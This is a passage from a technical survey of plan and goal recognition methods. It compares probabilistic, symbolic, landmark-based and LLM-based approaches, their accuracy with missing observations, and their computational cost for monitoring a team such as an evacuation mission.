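The limit of three unseen actions keeps the list of traces finite, but it affects the conclusions. Suppose the observer sees a break-in and allows for only two unseen actions. The observer then assumes that the intruder has taken at most three actions. Copying the data is the fourth step of a theft, so the observer concludes that the data is still safe. If the intruder took three unseen actions, that conclusion may be wrong.

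Geib and Goldman suggest running the program several times with a rising limit, or replacing the limit with a probability distribution over the number of unseen actions. In *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues (2019) estimate the number of missing observations automatically, which improved accuracy when very few actions were visible. None of these remedies would make it practical to list traces for the evacuation team, which sent one message for every 20 state changes, because a limit of three would usually exclude the true trace and a limit of 20 would leave far too many to list.

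### Comparing the cheapest plans

Ramírez and Geffner don't use a plan library. Like DARE, their method works from a description of the available actions, the starting situation and a list of possible goals, and a planner fills in the unseen actions.

In the 2009 version, the observer keeps a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it fits the record. In a block-stacking test with about 20 possible words to spell, an average of 10.3 goals remained when the observer saw 10% of the actions. The average fell to 3.7 at 30% and 1.2 at 100%.

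The 2009 rule assumes that agents never waste a step. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent that takes an indirect path across a grid with six possible destinations. The rule excludes all six, including the one the agent is heading for.

The 2010 version ranks the goals instead of excluding them. For each goal G and record O, the planner finds two costs: c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that fits the record, and c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood is

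P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>βΔ</sup>), where Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O).

The constant β represents how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows the calculation. An agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. Destination M is four squares above the starting square, L is three squares to the left of M, and R is three squares to the right of M. The observer sees the agent move up from the starting square. The priors are equal and β is 1.

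| Destination | Cheapest plan with the move | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | P(O given G) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.266 |
| M | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| R | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.266 |

The move lies on a shortest path to each of the three destinations, so the 2009 rule would keep all three and could not rank them. But an agent heading for L could have gone left first without lengthening its path, while an agent heading for M would have needed two extra moves to avoid going straight up. The move is therefore better evidence for M.

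The formula also allows for wasted steps. The agent's first six moves on the indirect path imply an extra cost of 0.83 if its destination is C and 3.17 if it is A. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.30 and 0.04, so C is now over seven times as likely as A, but neither is ruled out.

Ramírez and Geffner attach a marker to each observed action so that the planner produces a plan that fits the record. A marker switches on only if its action occurs after the previous observed action's marker is on. A plan fits the record if it ends with the last marker on. The planner can insert any steps needed between the observed actions, and it selects the steps that make the plan optimal.

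The method compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits the record with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Suppose four plans for a goal have the same lowest cost and only one fits the record. An agent choosing among them at random would produce the record a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a likelihood of one half.

Even so, it worked well with few observations. Ramírez and Geffner tested it on six kinds of problem, deleting actions at random from a complete plan. With 10% of the actions left, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the problem type, and with 50% left, it was always among them. However, ties made some of these answers vague. In the block-stacking problems, an average of six of the 20 goals tied for first place when 10% of the actions were left.

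Those results depend on a planner that finds the true minimum costs. With a faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the true goal in the block-stacking problems never ranked first when 10% of the plan was visible, and ranked first only 73% of the time when the whole plan was visible.

### When the agent is uncertain too

The 2010 method assumes that the agent knows its situation, but many agents have to search for things, as the evacuation helicopters had to search for the civilians. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), also by Ramírez and Geffner, covers such agents. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that can't see its whole situation and acts on how likely it thinks each possibility is.

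In one example, an agent is looking for item A, item B or both, and the items are in drawers. The prior probabilities of these three goals are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Item | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The agent knows these probabilities. When it looks in the right drawer, it has a 1 in 5 chance of overlooking the item. The observer sees the agent open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again, and may have missed other actions in between.

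Going back to drawer 1 makes sense for an agent that wants A. It starts with drawer 1 because A is probably there. If it does not see A, the probability that A is in drawer 1 falls to 0.12/0.52, or 0.23, so it tries drawer 2. If it does not see A there either, it has searched both drawers once and the probabilities return to 0.6 and 0.4, so it goes back to drawer 1.

An agent that always opened the most likely drawer would do this in 20% of its searches for A. If it were looking for B, it would start with drawer 2, and would open drawers 1, 2 and 1 in that order, with others in between, in only about 4% of searches.

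Ramírez and Geffner's agent is less predictable. Their planner estimates Q, the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes a given action now. The program then simulates the agent many times for each goal, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e<sup>−βQ</sup>, so that cheap actions are likely but not certain. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, which would make the most expensive actions the likeliest.) It also draws at random what the agent sees in each drawer. The likelihood of the record is approximately

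P(O | G) ≈ m<sub>O</sub> / m,

where m is the number of simulations for that goal and m<sub>O</sub> is the number that contain the observed actions in order.

For the drawers, this gives posteriors of 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both. Ramírez and Geffner do not report the counts behind these figures, but the invented counts below have the right proportions.

| Goal | Prior | Matching simulations out of 10,000 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
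|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1,325 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.4 | 775 | 0.031 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.2 | 800 | 0.016 | 0.16 |

The record is only 1.7 times as likely if the agent wants A as if the agent wants B. If the agent always opened the most likely drawer, the ratio would be more than five. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how consistently the observer thinks the agent chooses the best action.

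Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on the drawers problem and two others. In one, an office worker wants to print an article, get coffee, or both, and the printer may be jammed or out of paper. In the other, a cook makes one of five dishes and has to find the ingredients in the cupboards. The program ran 10,000 simulations for each goal, and the table shows how often it ranked the true goal first.

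| Problem | 30% of actions seen | 50% seen | 70% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kitchen | 73% | 85% | 95% |
| Drawers | 77% | 80% | 93% |

They also report an accuracy of 86% for the kitchen at 30%, but this measure gives credit for every wrong goal the program rejects. With five dishes, a program that rejected all of them would score 80%. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) uses a similar measure, so its accuracy figures are not comparable with those of studies that count only the true goal.

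Counting matching simulations becomes unreliable when the record is unusual. If an agent with the true goal would produce a particular record once in 100,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that none of 10,000 simulations will match. The program would then give the true goal a likelihood of zero. Long records are especially likely to cause this problem because a simulation has to match every observed action.

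### When a gap is itself evidence

In the basic form of Ramírez and Geffner's methods, a trace either fits the record or doesn't. The methods don't model how actions came to be missing, so a trace with two unseen actions fits as well as one with 40, even if the observer would hardly ever miss 40.

An observer can safely ignore how a report came about only if the chance of receiving it is the same under each possibility it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and Grünwald and Halpern discuss it in *Updating Probabilities* (2003).

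This condition fails in the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, hoping for a car, and the host opens door 3 to show a goat. Doors 1 and 2 remain possible. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and would have chosen door 3 half the time. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so the probability is 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, not 1/2 each.

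The same error can occur with the computer intruder. Suppose theft and vandalism are equally likely beforehand, the intruder has finished, and the record shows a scan, a break-in and a clean-up. The observer missed two actions if the goal was theft (gaining root privileges and copying the data), but only one if it was vandalism (changing the web page). The three recorded actions are equally visible under either goal, so only the missing actions can help the observer tell the goals apart. The figures below are invented.

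| How actions go missing | Chance of the gap, theft | Chance of the gap, vandalism | Posterior for theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer ignores the matter | not used | not used | 0.50 |
| The observer misses any action half the time | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The observer misses each theft action 80% of the time, but a changed web page only 5% of the time | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

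An observer who ignored the gap would be wrong in the other two cases, in opposite directions. The middle row also shows that ignoring a gap can be a mistake even when loss is random. The observer is equally likely to miss any action, but the theft explanation requires more missed actions. Random loss satisfies Grünwald and Halpern's condition here only if every remaining explanation has the same number of missing actions.

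In the last row, the loss is selective because it depends on what the action was. Teams that use STEAM produce such gaps because they leave out steps that teammates can see for themselves. Overseer allows for this through μ, which can differ for each change of plan.

Ramírez and Geffner offer a remedy for the extreme case of actions that the observer could not have missed. In their 2009 method, the observer deletes any such action from the planner's options if it is not in the record. In their 2011 method, the observer discards simulations in which such an action occurs more often than in the record. If nobody could change the web page unnoticed, either method would rule out vandalism. For actions that might be missed, the observer needs probabilities like those in the table.

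Treating the absence of a sighting as evidence can help considerably. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* describes an observer with a limited field of view that tries to work out which of three places on a grid an agent is heading for. The researchers gave the same observations to two methods. One treated "not seen" as missing data, and the other used it as evidence that the agent was not in the visible area. The second method did better in all six combinations of grid size and starting distance. It identified the goal earlier and more securely, because an agent not seen on the way to one place is more likely to be going somewhere else.

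An observer may not know how the record was selected. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for such cases. A simpler precaution is to try a range of assumptions. If the observer of the intruder assumed a chance of missing a changed web page between 5% and 50%, and kept the other figures in the last row, the posterior for theft would range from 0.93 to 0.56. Theft would remain the better explanation, but the observer could not be very confident in it.

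### Accuracy as the observed share falls

Some recent tests remove actions from anywhere in a finished plan, which usually leaves a few late actions that help reveal the goal. Others stop the record partway through, when the agent may not yet have done anything that distinguishes its goal.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) models how a goal produces a record. The agent breaks the goal into smaller tasks, carries them out in some permitted order, and has completed an unknown number of them so far. The observer detects each action with a fixed probability. The model therefore allows for random gaps, unlike Ramírez and Geffner's, but not for some actions being easier to see than others.

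The full model and a simpler one based only on the costs of plans were tested on a cook preparing one of more than 1,000 combinations of courses, with and without a random 20% of the actions removed. The test measured how often each model ranked the true goal first.

| Model and record | 20% of plan so far | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, no gaps | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
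| Full model, with gaps | 4.9% | 21.8% | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| Costs only, no gaps | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.3% |
| Costs only, with gaps | 3.9% | 29.3% | 75.3% | 86.2% |

Gaps hurt the full model more than the simpler one, even though the full model was designed to allow for them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cooks in the test always followed the optimal plan, which the simpler model assumes and the full model does not. They suggest that gaps left the full model less able to cope with this mismatch.

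Many of the early errors arose instead because the program saved time by calculating probabilities for only five candidate goals, which a planner picked. When the cook was 20% of the way through and the record had gaps, the true goal was among the five only 17.2% of the time, so no method of ranking them could have scored higher than that.

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) removed actions at random from finished plans. They gave language models a formal description of the possible actions, the starting situation and the candidate goals, but no training examples. They compared the models with a method based on landmarks, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. This method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that appear in the record. The table shows how often the true goal was among those each method ranked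 first, averaged over four kinds of problem.

| Share of actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

With 10% of the plan visible, GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, seems to do much better than the landmark method if there is no penalty for naming extra goals. It named an average of 4.9 out of 14.5 goals as joint favourites, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. When Gusmão and colleagues gave each correct answer less credit the more goals it named, landmarks led by 39% to 28%. With the full plan visible, GPT-OSS-20B led slightly on this measure, by 94% to 89%.

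Showing GPT-4o more of the plan hardly improved its results. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general expectations about likely goals instead of combining the observations. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, made better use of the evidence but often settled on one goal too early.

Some errors came directly from the gaps. Missing actions could make an agent appear to put down a block it had never picked up, and the prompt did not mention that the record might be incomplete. GPT-5.4 sometimes recognised that it was seeing part of a longer plan. GPT-OSS-20B ignored the inconsistency in one problem, and in another it concluded that it could not infer anything and scored all the goals equally. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, sometimes declared the sequence impossible and refused to answer. Stating in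 the prompt that the record was incomplete might have prevented some of these failures.

A short record of human activity can be quite informative. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) describes a system that infers the purpose of a series of everyday actions, such as a morning routine, from its opening part. After a quarter of the actions, the system did almost no better than a simple comparison model given only the names of the actions. Halfway through, it was clearly ahead of that model and identified the purpose 77.5% of the time.

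## How fast can the observer answer questions during execution?

An operator who asks whether the transports have reached the civilians needs an answer while the mission is still under way. Overseer updates its beliefs at every tick, so it has roughly one second for each update. A method that took a minute per update would soon fall too far behind to be useful, even if it were accurate.

### Why a general network is too slow

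A dynamic Bayesian network is a Bayesian network that repeats the same variables for every tick. Each copy, called a time slice, describes the situation at one moment, and arrows between slices describe how it changes. The observer carries its belief state forward from one slice to the next and discards the old slices.

The belief state can grow exponentially because it has to cover combinations of variables. Suppose a motorist's preferred speed is unrelated to the exit they want. The motorist then moves into the slow lane, either because they prefer to drive slowly or because their exit is near. If the observer later rules out a nearby exit, a preference for slow driving becomes more likely. Separate probabilities for speed and exit can no longer express what the observer knows, so it needs a probability for every combination of the two. As evidence accumulates, such links spread to most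 of the variables, and a table covering every combination of n yes-or-no variables has 2<sup>n</sup> entries.

Kaminka and colleagues worked out how much computation this would require for Overseer. For a hierarchy of M plans, the network needs up to 4M + M² variables: four per plan, for whether it is running and whether it has finished in this tick and the next, and one for a possible message on each transition. Standard inference can then take O(2<sup>M²</sup>) steps per tick for a single agent, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than 2<sup>M²</sup>, ignoring constant factors. With 40 plans, 2<sup>M²</sup> is about 10<sup>481</sup>. Linking N agents in one network raises the bound to O(2<sup>M²N</sup>).

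For one agent, this bound is far higher than necessary. It allows for every combination of true and false, but an agent can follow only one path through the hierarchy at a time. With 40 plans, the agent is either executing one of the bottom steps or blocked at the end of some plan, which gives fewer than 80 possible states. A method that uses this structure can be both exact and fast.

No method can be fast for every network unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. Bui, Venkatesh and West (2002) point out in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as those problems, and that approximate inference is also NP-hard if it must guarantee a limit on its error. Faster methods therefore restrict the plans, the evidence or the questions, or accept some error.

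### A grammar for drivers

Pynadath and Wellman wanted answers within seconds for traffic and air combat, where approximate methods for general networks still took minutes. Their solution, in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, is a grammar whose rules expand plans into subplans and subplans into actions, just as the rules of an ordinary grammar expand a sentence into phrases and phrases into words.

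Their main example is a car on a three-lane, one-way highway. The plan Drive can expand into Pass followed by more driving, and Pass can expand into a move to the left lane and then back to the right. The probability of each rule depends on the state of the road and the driver. For instance, drivers seldom pass if they are close to their exit or if the car in front is already going faster than they want to.

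The full model has 14 plans, 7 actions and 15 features of the situation. The observer can see 12 of these features, such as the positions and speeds of the cars. The other three are the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. A general dynamic Bayesian network for this model would need a belief state with more than 10<sup>25</sup> entries.

The grammar method avoids most of these entries partly by storing probabilities only for states that fit what the observer can see. Of about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> states, only 18 remained possible in the test, because most of the features were visible.

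It also keeps separate tables for each level of the plan hierarchy. From one step to the next, a subplan may continue, or it may end and give way to the next subplan in the same rule. Neither change involves a choice. If the whole rule has ended, the driver chooses a new one, and this choice depends only on the current state and the plan being expanded. The method therefore has no table for every combination of plans across levels. The size of its belief state is proportional to

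R × P × d × m,

where R is the number of states that fit the observations, P the number of rules, d the number of levels and m the length of the longest rule. In the traffic model this is 18 × 37 × 6 × 3, or about 12,000.

A full cycle took one second of processor time on a Sun Sparc, a workstation of the period. In that second, the program explained the latest observation, predicted the next plans and actions, and updated its belief state.

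For an eavesdropper, the method's main drawback is that it cannot use direct evidence about plans. Pynadath and Wellman give the example of a driver who radios the rest of a convoy about an intended lane change. Using that message would create new links between the tables, which would probably make inference much slower. All of Overseer's evidence consists of messages like this one.

The rules must also put subplans in a fixed order, and an agent cannot do two things at once. A plan can influence the world only through actions, so the researchers had to add signalling as an action to connect the turn indicator with the driver's intentions. Finally, the time per update grows with the square of R. Inferring a fourth hidden trait with three possible values could raise R from 18 to 54, and each update would then take about nine times as long.

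### Sampling possible histories

Bui and colleagues developed their abstract hidden Markov model for observers who cannot see the situation exactly. It describes a person's behaviour as a hierarchy of policies, or rules for choosing what to do next from the current position. A top-level policy, such as leaving the building by the left entrance, selects a lower one, such as going to the door of the room. That policy selects others, down to single moves between squares on a grid. When a policy ends, the one above it selects again. Cameras report the person's position with some error, so the true position is hidden.

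The belief state can grow exponentially with the number of policy levels, K. Updating it becomes easy, however, if the observer knows the person's past positions and when each policy began and ended. Each level then depends directly only on the levels next to it. High-level policies rarely end, so most updates affect only the lowest levels, and the average time per update does not depend on K.

In practice the observer knows neither the positions nor the endings, so the program estimates them using n samples, each a possible history of positions and endings. When a camera report arrives, the program extends each sample with a new position that fits the report, randomly chooses which policies have just ended, and gives more weight to samples that predicted the report well. It then calculates the exact probabilities of the policies for each sample, assuming that history is true, and averages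 the results by weight. This combination of sampling and exact calculation is called a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter. Updating the samples takes O(n) steps on average, and answering a question takes O(nK).

An ordinary particle filter also samples the policies, so it needs many more samples than the combined method. In a simulated building, its typical error with n samples was about 0.26/√n, compared with 0.055/√n for the combined method. For an error of 0.01, the ordinary filter would need about 680 samples and the combined method about 30. Each sample takes more computation in the combined method, but it still reached the same accuracy in about an eighth of the computing time. With real camera data, it took about a fifth of the time.

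Bui and colleagues also ran the method in real time on two computers. Six cameras covered a corridor, a laboratory and two offices, and sent about two position reports a second. As one man first headed towards the left entrance, the probability that he would leave that way rose. It stayed level while he was in the laboratory, because the model treated movements there as unrelated to the choice of exit. It dropped when he came out and turned right into an office, and approached 1 when he left the office and turned left. When he stopped at a computer, the program at first gave equal probabilities to his using it and walking past. The probability that he was using it rose the longer he stood there.

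In these examples, the program kept up and gave sensible answers, but two people's walks are too few to measure its accuracy. The model also allows only one top-level policy at a time, so it cannot represent someone who interrupts one task to do another. Like the grammar, it accepts evidence about the situation but not about plans. It would probably also need many more samples if reports were as rare as the evacuation team's messages, because its guesses would diverge between reports and few might fit the next one.

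Bui and colleagues expected the grammar method's computation to grow exponentially with the number of levels in the hierarchy, whereas Pynadath and Wellman's bound grows only linearly. The disagreement is about whether an observer can treat the levels separately. Bui and colleagues proved that it can if it knows when and in what state the current plan began, but noted that this can fail if either is unknown. The grammar's tables do not record starting times. Pynadath and Wellman state that they have proved their algorithm correct, but if the objection holds, their separate tables omit some links between levels and the answers are not always exact.

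### What Overseer's shortcuts save

Overseer instead relies on truthful messages and the Markov assumption. An update for one agent therefore takes a single pass over the plans in the hierarchy and the links between them. If the number of links grows in proportion to the number of plans, M, this takes O(M) steps. Running a separate recogniser for each of N agents takes O(MN) steps.

Linking the recognisers for each pair of agents and each joint plan requires up to M × N(N − 1)/2 links. The complexity is therefore at least O(MN²), and probably much higher because of the combinations in which agents disagree.

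YOYO\*, which keeps one hierarchy for the whole team, needs only O(M) steps in a tick without messages. If one agent sends a message, the algorithm also goes through the team hierarchy once. That hierarchy gains one entry for each new agent, so the total is O(M + N). The table applies these formulas to a hierarchy of 40 plans. Its figures show how the work grows, but they are not running times because the formulas leave out constant factors.

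| Agents | Separate recognisers (MN) | Linked recognisers, at least (MN²) | YOYO\*, one message (M + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 440 | 4,840 | 51 |
| 20 | 800 | 16,000 | 60 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 140 |

The worst case for YOYO\* is a tick in which every agent sends a message about a different plan. Sorting the messages takes O(N) steps, and the algorithm may then have to go through both hierarchies once for each of up to M plans. Kaminka and colleagues give the total as O(N + M² + MN). This is too pessimistic for a small team, because 11 agents that send one message each can announce at most 11 plans, not 40.

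Such a tick never occurred in their runs. Each run had dozens of exchanges, and several agents sent messages at once in only four or five of them. In all but one of these, the agents named the same plan, which YOYO\* handles as a single update. About once per run, three agents could be expected to announce different plans at the same time. That tick would take three times as much computation as usual, adding about 0.2% to the total for a 900-tick run. The worst case would matter more if a team's agents sent messages constantly, but the operator would then have less need for plan recognition.

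YOYO\* also uses less memory. Each new agent adds one entry, while an array of separate recognisers grows by a whole plan hierarchy. YOYO\* needed much less memory than the array in the evacuation and in the researchers' partly built versions for simulated battles and robot soccer. The researchers assessed speed using formulas and counts of updates, and did not report times in seconds.

The program can read the answer to a question about the present directly from its belief state. A forecast takes longer because the program has to move a copy of its beliefs forward tick by tick. Looking five minutes ahead with 40 plans would take 300 passes, or about 12,000 plan updates, which is little work for a computer. The forecast should not assume that the agents will stay silent, so the program would have to make two changes to the copy. It would set every μ to 0, so that belief could pass to steps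 that agents usually announce, and release any belief held in blocked states.

### Matching without probabilities

An observer can save more work by checking which hypotheses are possible without calculating how likely they are. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and colleagues take this approach, and their program also uses the duration limits described earlier. *Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand, 2009) analyses how much computation the method needs and extends it.

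The program first finds the plan steps that match an observation. In robot soccer, an observation might include whether the player has the ball, whether the goal is visible and how far away the other players are. Checking F features against each of L plan steps would take O(FL) time. To avoid this, the program builds a decision tree before the game. The tree tests each feature at most once and leads directly to the matching steps, so matching takes O(F + L) time.

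The original tree could need a lot of memory because a plan step had to appear on every branch for any feature irrelevant to it. Three steps that each depend on a different yes-or-no feature produce a tree with eight end points, and 20 such steps would produce about a million. The 2009 version adds a branch for steps to which a feature is irrelevant, so memory usually grows only in proportion to the number of plan steps. It can still grow exponentially if steps accept several overlapping values of the same feature.

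The program next checks whether the matching steps make sense in sequence. It marks each one with the time of the observation, then works upwards through the plans that contain it. A mark is valid only if the step or plan was already marked at the previous observation, directly follows one that was, or can come first. In one example, a player takes up position, a step that occurs in four places in the library. One occurrence fails because the steps before it have not happened, and another because it belongs to the plan for scoring, which can only follow an attack. The player must therefore be starting to defend or to attack.

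Processing each observation takes O(L) time. The program stores the marks and assembles hypotheses only when someone asks for them. It can report in O(L) time everything the agent might be doing now, and it can also reconstruct the sequences of steps that might have led there.

The result is an unranked list, which would often have been too long to help the evacuation's operator. To account for unseen steps, a designer can label a step as one the observer may miss, which lets the program skip it when checking the sequence. But Avrahami-Zilberbrand warns that many such labels slow the program down and increase the number of hypotheses, and the first and last steps of a sequence cannot have them. A team that announces one change in 20 would need labels on almost every step.

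A hybrid version adds probabilities only after the symbolic program has removed the impossible hypotheses. It runs in O(LDT) time for T observations and a library with L steps and D levels. It can also rank hypotheses by both their probability and how much they matter to the observer. Avrahami-Zilberbrand gives the example of a man who enters a liquor store with a gun in his pocket. The probability of a robbery is only 0.022 in her figures, but if a robbery would cost the owner 100 and shopping would cost nothing, the expected cost is 2.2, which is a reason to keep watching him. An operator could use such a ranking to look for unlikely but serious failures.

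Other recognisers that use plan libraries have become faster by answering fewer questions. According to *SLIM* (2017), the program YAPPR became more efficient by no longer representing plans explicitly, so it reports the probability of each goal but not the plan the agent is following. A later extension calculates upper and lower limits on these probabilities to reduce the search, but it too reports only goals. Neither program would have given the operator new information about the evacuation team, because everyone already knew the team's goal.

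### Running the planner less often

Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, which compares optimal plans with and without the observed actions, must run a planner twice for each goal. If the observer wants a new answer after every action, 20 possible goals and 15 actions require 600 runs. Each run may be slow because planning is computationally hard.

Landmarks, the facts or actions that no plan for a goal can avoid, make most of this work unnecessary. To stack block A on block B, for example, a hoist must at some point be holding A. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks either to score goals directly or to discard unlikely ones before running a planner. If landmarks ruled out 15 of 20 goals, the planner would need 10 runs per answer instead of 40.

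The program finds the landmarks for each goal before it sees any actions. Finding all of them can be as hard as planning, but the program can find many quickly by using a simplified version of the problem in which actions never undo anything. Gusmão and colleagues give the time to score a whole record as O(G × L × O), where G is the number of goals, L the number of landmarks per goal and O the number of observed actions. Their block-stacking problems had about 20 goals with 16 landmarks each, so checking a new action against every landmark would take about 320 simple comparisons.

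The timings suggest that processing the observed actions takes up a small part of the running time. In the block-stacking problems, the landmark program took an average of 2.9 seconds when given about two actions and 1.7 seconds when given about 14. If processing the actions had taken most of the time, the program would have been slower on the longer records.

*Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) reported that an early version was ten times as fast as the leading planning-based method and also more accurate. The 2019 article again reports much faster recognition, but claims only that accuracy is comparable to that of other methods and often higher.

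Not all landmarks are useful evidence. Pereira and colleagues' method also counted facts that were already true at the start, which are landmarks by definition. Suppose eight of goal A's ten landmarks and one of goal B's four are true from the start. Before the agent has done anything, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.25. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) found that leaving out the initial facts improved recognition.

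Landmark scores rank goals, but they are not probabilities and don't identify the plan. They also leave out evidence from actions that are typical of a goal but not essential to it. If two routes to a destination are equally good, neither is a landmark, so seeing the agent on one adds nothing to the score.

Goal mirroring, which Vered and Kaminka developed, still uses a planner but runs it less often. At the start, the observer finds an optimal plan for each goal. After each observation, it plans from the agent's current position to each goal and adds the cost of what the agent has already done. Each goal's score is the cost of its original plan divided by this total. The score is 1 if the agent has wasted no effort on the way to that goal, and detours lower it. With 20 goals and 15 actions, this takes 320 planner runs instead of 600. The observer can avoid more runs by not replanning while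 the agent follows the expected route, and by dropping goals that the agent is clearly moving away from.

Mirroring can miss distinctions that the 2010 method finds. In the earlier grid example, mirroring would give all three destinations a score of 1 after the agent's first move, whereas the 2010 method favoured M. Mirroring also requires the observer to know the agent's current position and the cost of its path so far, which an eavesdropper usually doesn't know.

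Learned recognisers do most of their computation before the agent starts acting. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* describes a system that trains a neural network to pursue each possible goal, then compares the agent's observed actions with what each network would have done. No planner runs during recognition, but adding a goal requires more training. Training on past behaviour can help when there are very many goals. For the 3,185 destinations in *HiVAE*, running a planner twice per destination would take 6,370 runs for every new observation. However, if the agent behaves unlike anything in the training data, the network may give a quick but wrong answer.

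### The methods compared

In the table, M is the number of plans in the hierarchy, N the number of agents, n the number of samples, K the number of policy levels, F the number of observed features, and L the number of plan steps in the library.

| Method | Preparation | Cost per update | Questions it can answer | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dynamic Bayesian network | Define the variables and their probabilities | Up to O(2<sup>M²</sup>) for one agent | Any question about the variables in the current slices | The current slice contains everything relevant to the next |
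| State-dependent grammar | Write the rules and their probabilities | Grows with the square of the number of possible hidden states | Current and next plans, and hidden traits, with probabilities | Subplans have a fixed order; no direct evidence about plans |
| Abstract hidden Markov model | Define the policies and the camera errors | O(n) on average, plus O(nK) per question | Current policy at each level, with approximate probabilities | One top-level policy; frequent position reports |
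| Overseer, separate agents | Supply the script, durations, π and μ | O(MN) | Each agent's present and future plans, with probabilities | Truthful messages; independent agents |
| YOYO\* | The same, with team-wide π and μ and a team hierarchy | O(M + N) if one agent sends a message | Present and future plans of the team and its parts, with probabilities | Truthful messages; teammates agree on joint plans |
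| Symbolic matching | Build the decision tree | O(F + L) | Possible current plans and past sequences, unranked | A complete library; few unseen steps |
| Ramírez and Geffner (2010) | Describe the actions and goals | Two planner runs per goal | Probability of each goal | The agent prefers cheap plans |
| Landmarks | Find the landmarks for each goal | Proportional to goals × landmarks | Ranking of goals | Enough of the essential actions are visible |
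| Goal mirroring | One planner run per goal | Up to one planner run per goal | Ranking of goals | Efficient agent; known current position |
| Learned recognisers | Train the networks | Evaluate the networks | Ranking or probability of goals | The agent behaves as in training |

The reported times do not show which method is fastest, because the computers and tasks differed. Pynadath and Wellman used a workstation from around 2000, Bui and colleagues used two early PCs, and Gusmão and colleagues used a modern server processor. The tasks ranged from inferring a driver's next manoeuvre to choosing among 20 arrangements of blocks. A fair comparison would run the programs on the same computer with the same record and measure the longest delay as well as the average, since an operator may ask a question during the slowest update.

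## Can plans be inferred from messages in ordinary language?

Overseer can process a message in a single pass because every message names a plan and marks its start or end. People planning a rescue in a chat window don't write such explicit messages. In one conversation, someone gives the order in which a red robot should inspect four rooms, then adds "Oops I meant (B, D, C, A) for Red." The correction doesn't mention inspecting anything, makes sense only with the previous message, and concerns actions that nobody has started.

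To learn from such messages, an observer needs an utterance model, an estimate of how likely speakers are to use certain words if they have a certain plan. In Overseer's formula for start messages, this adds one factor, P(u | W, X), the probability that an agent announcing the change from W to X chooses the words u:

P(X<sub>t+1</sub> | u, E) ∝ Σ<sub>W</sub> P(u | W, X) × μ(W,X) × π(W,X) × b(W, blocked).

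In the earlier land-troops example, the products for the pick-up and the set-down were 0.30 and 0.05 before including this factor. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect of different wordings.

| Message | P(u) at the pick-up | P(u) at the set-down | Probability of the pick-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of land-troops (fixed format) | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| "Going in now" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
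| "Going in to get them" | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.996 |
| "Nearly home, going in" | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Ordinary language can therefore be more informative than a plan's name, which is the same for both landings. But the formula still assumes that the pilot is announcing a change. In conversation, the same words might be a proposal, a question or a joke.

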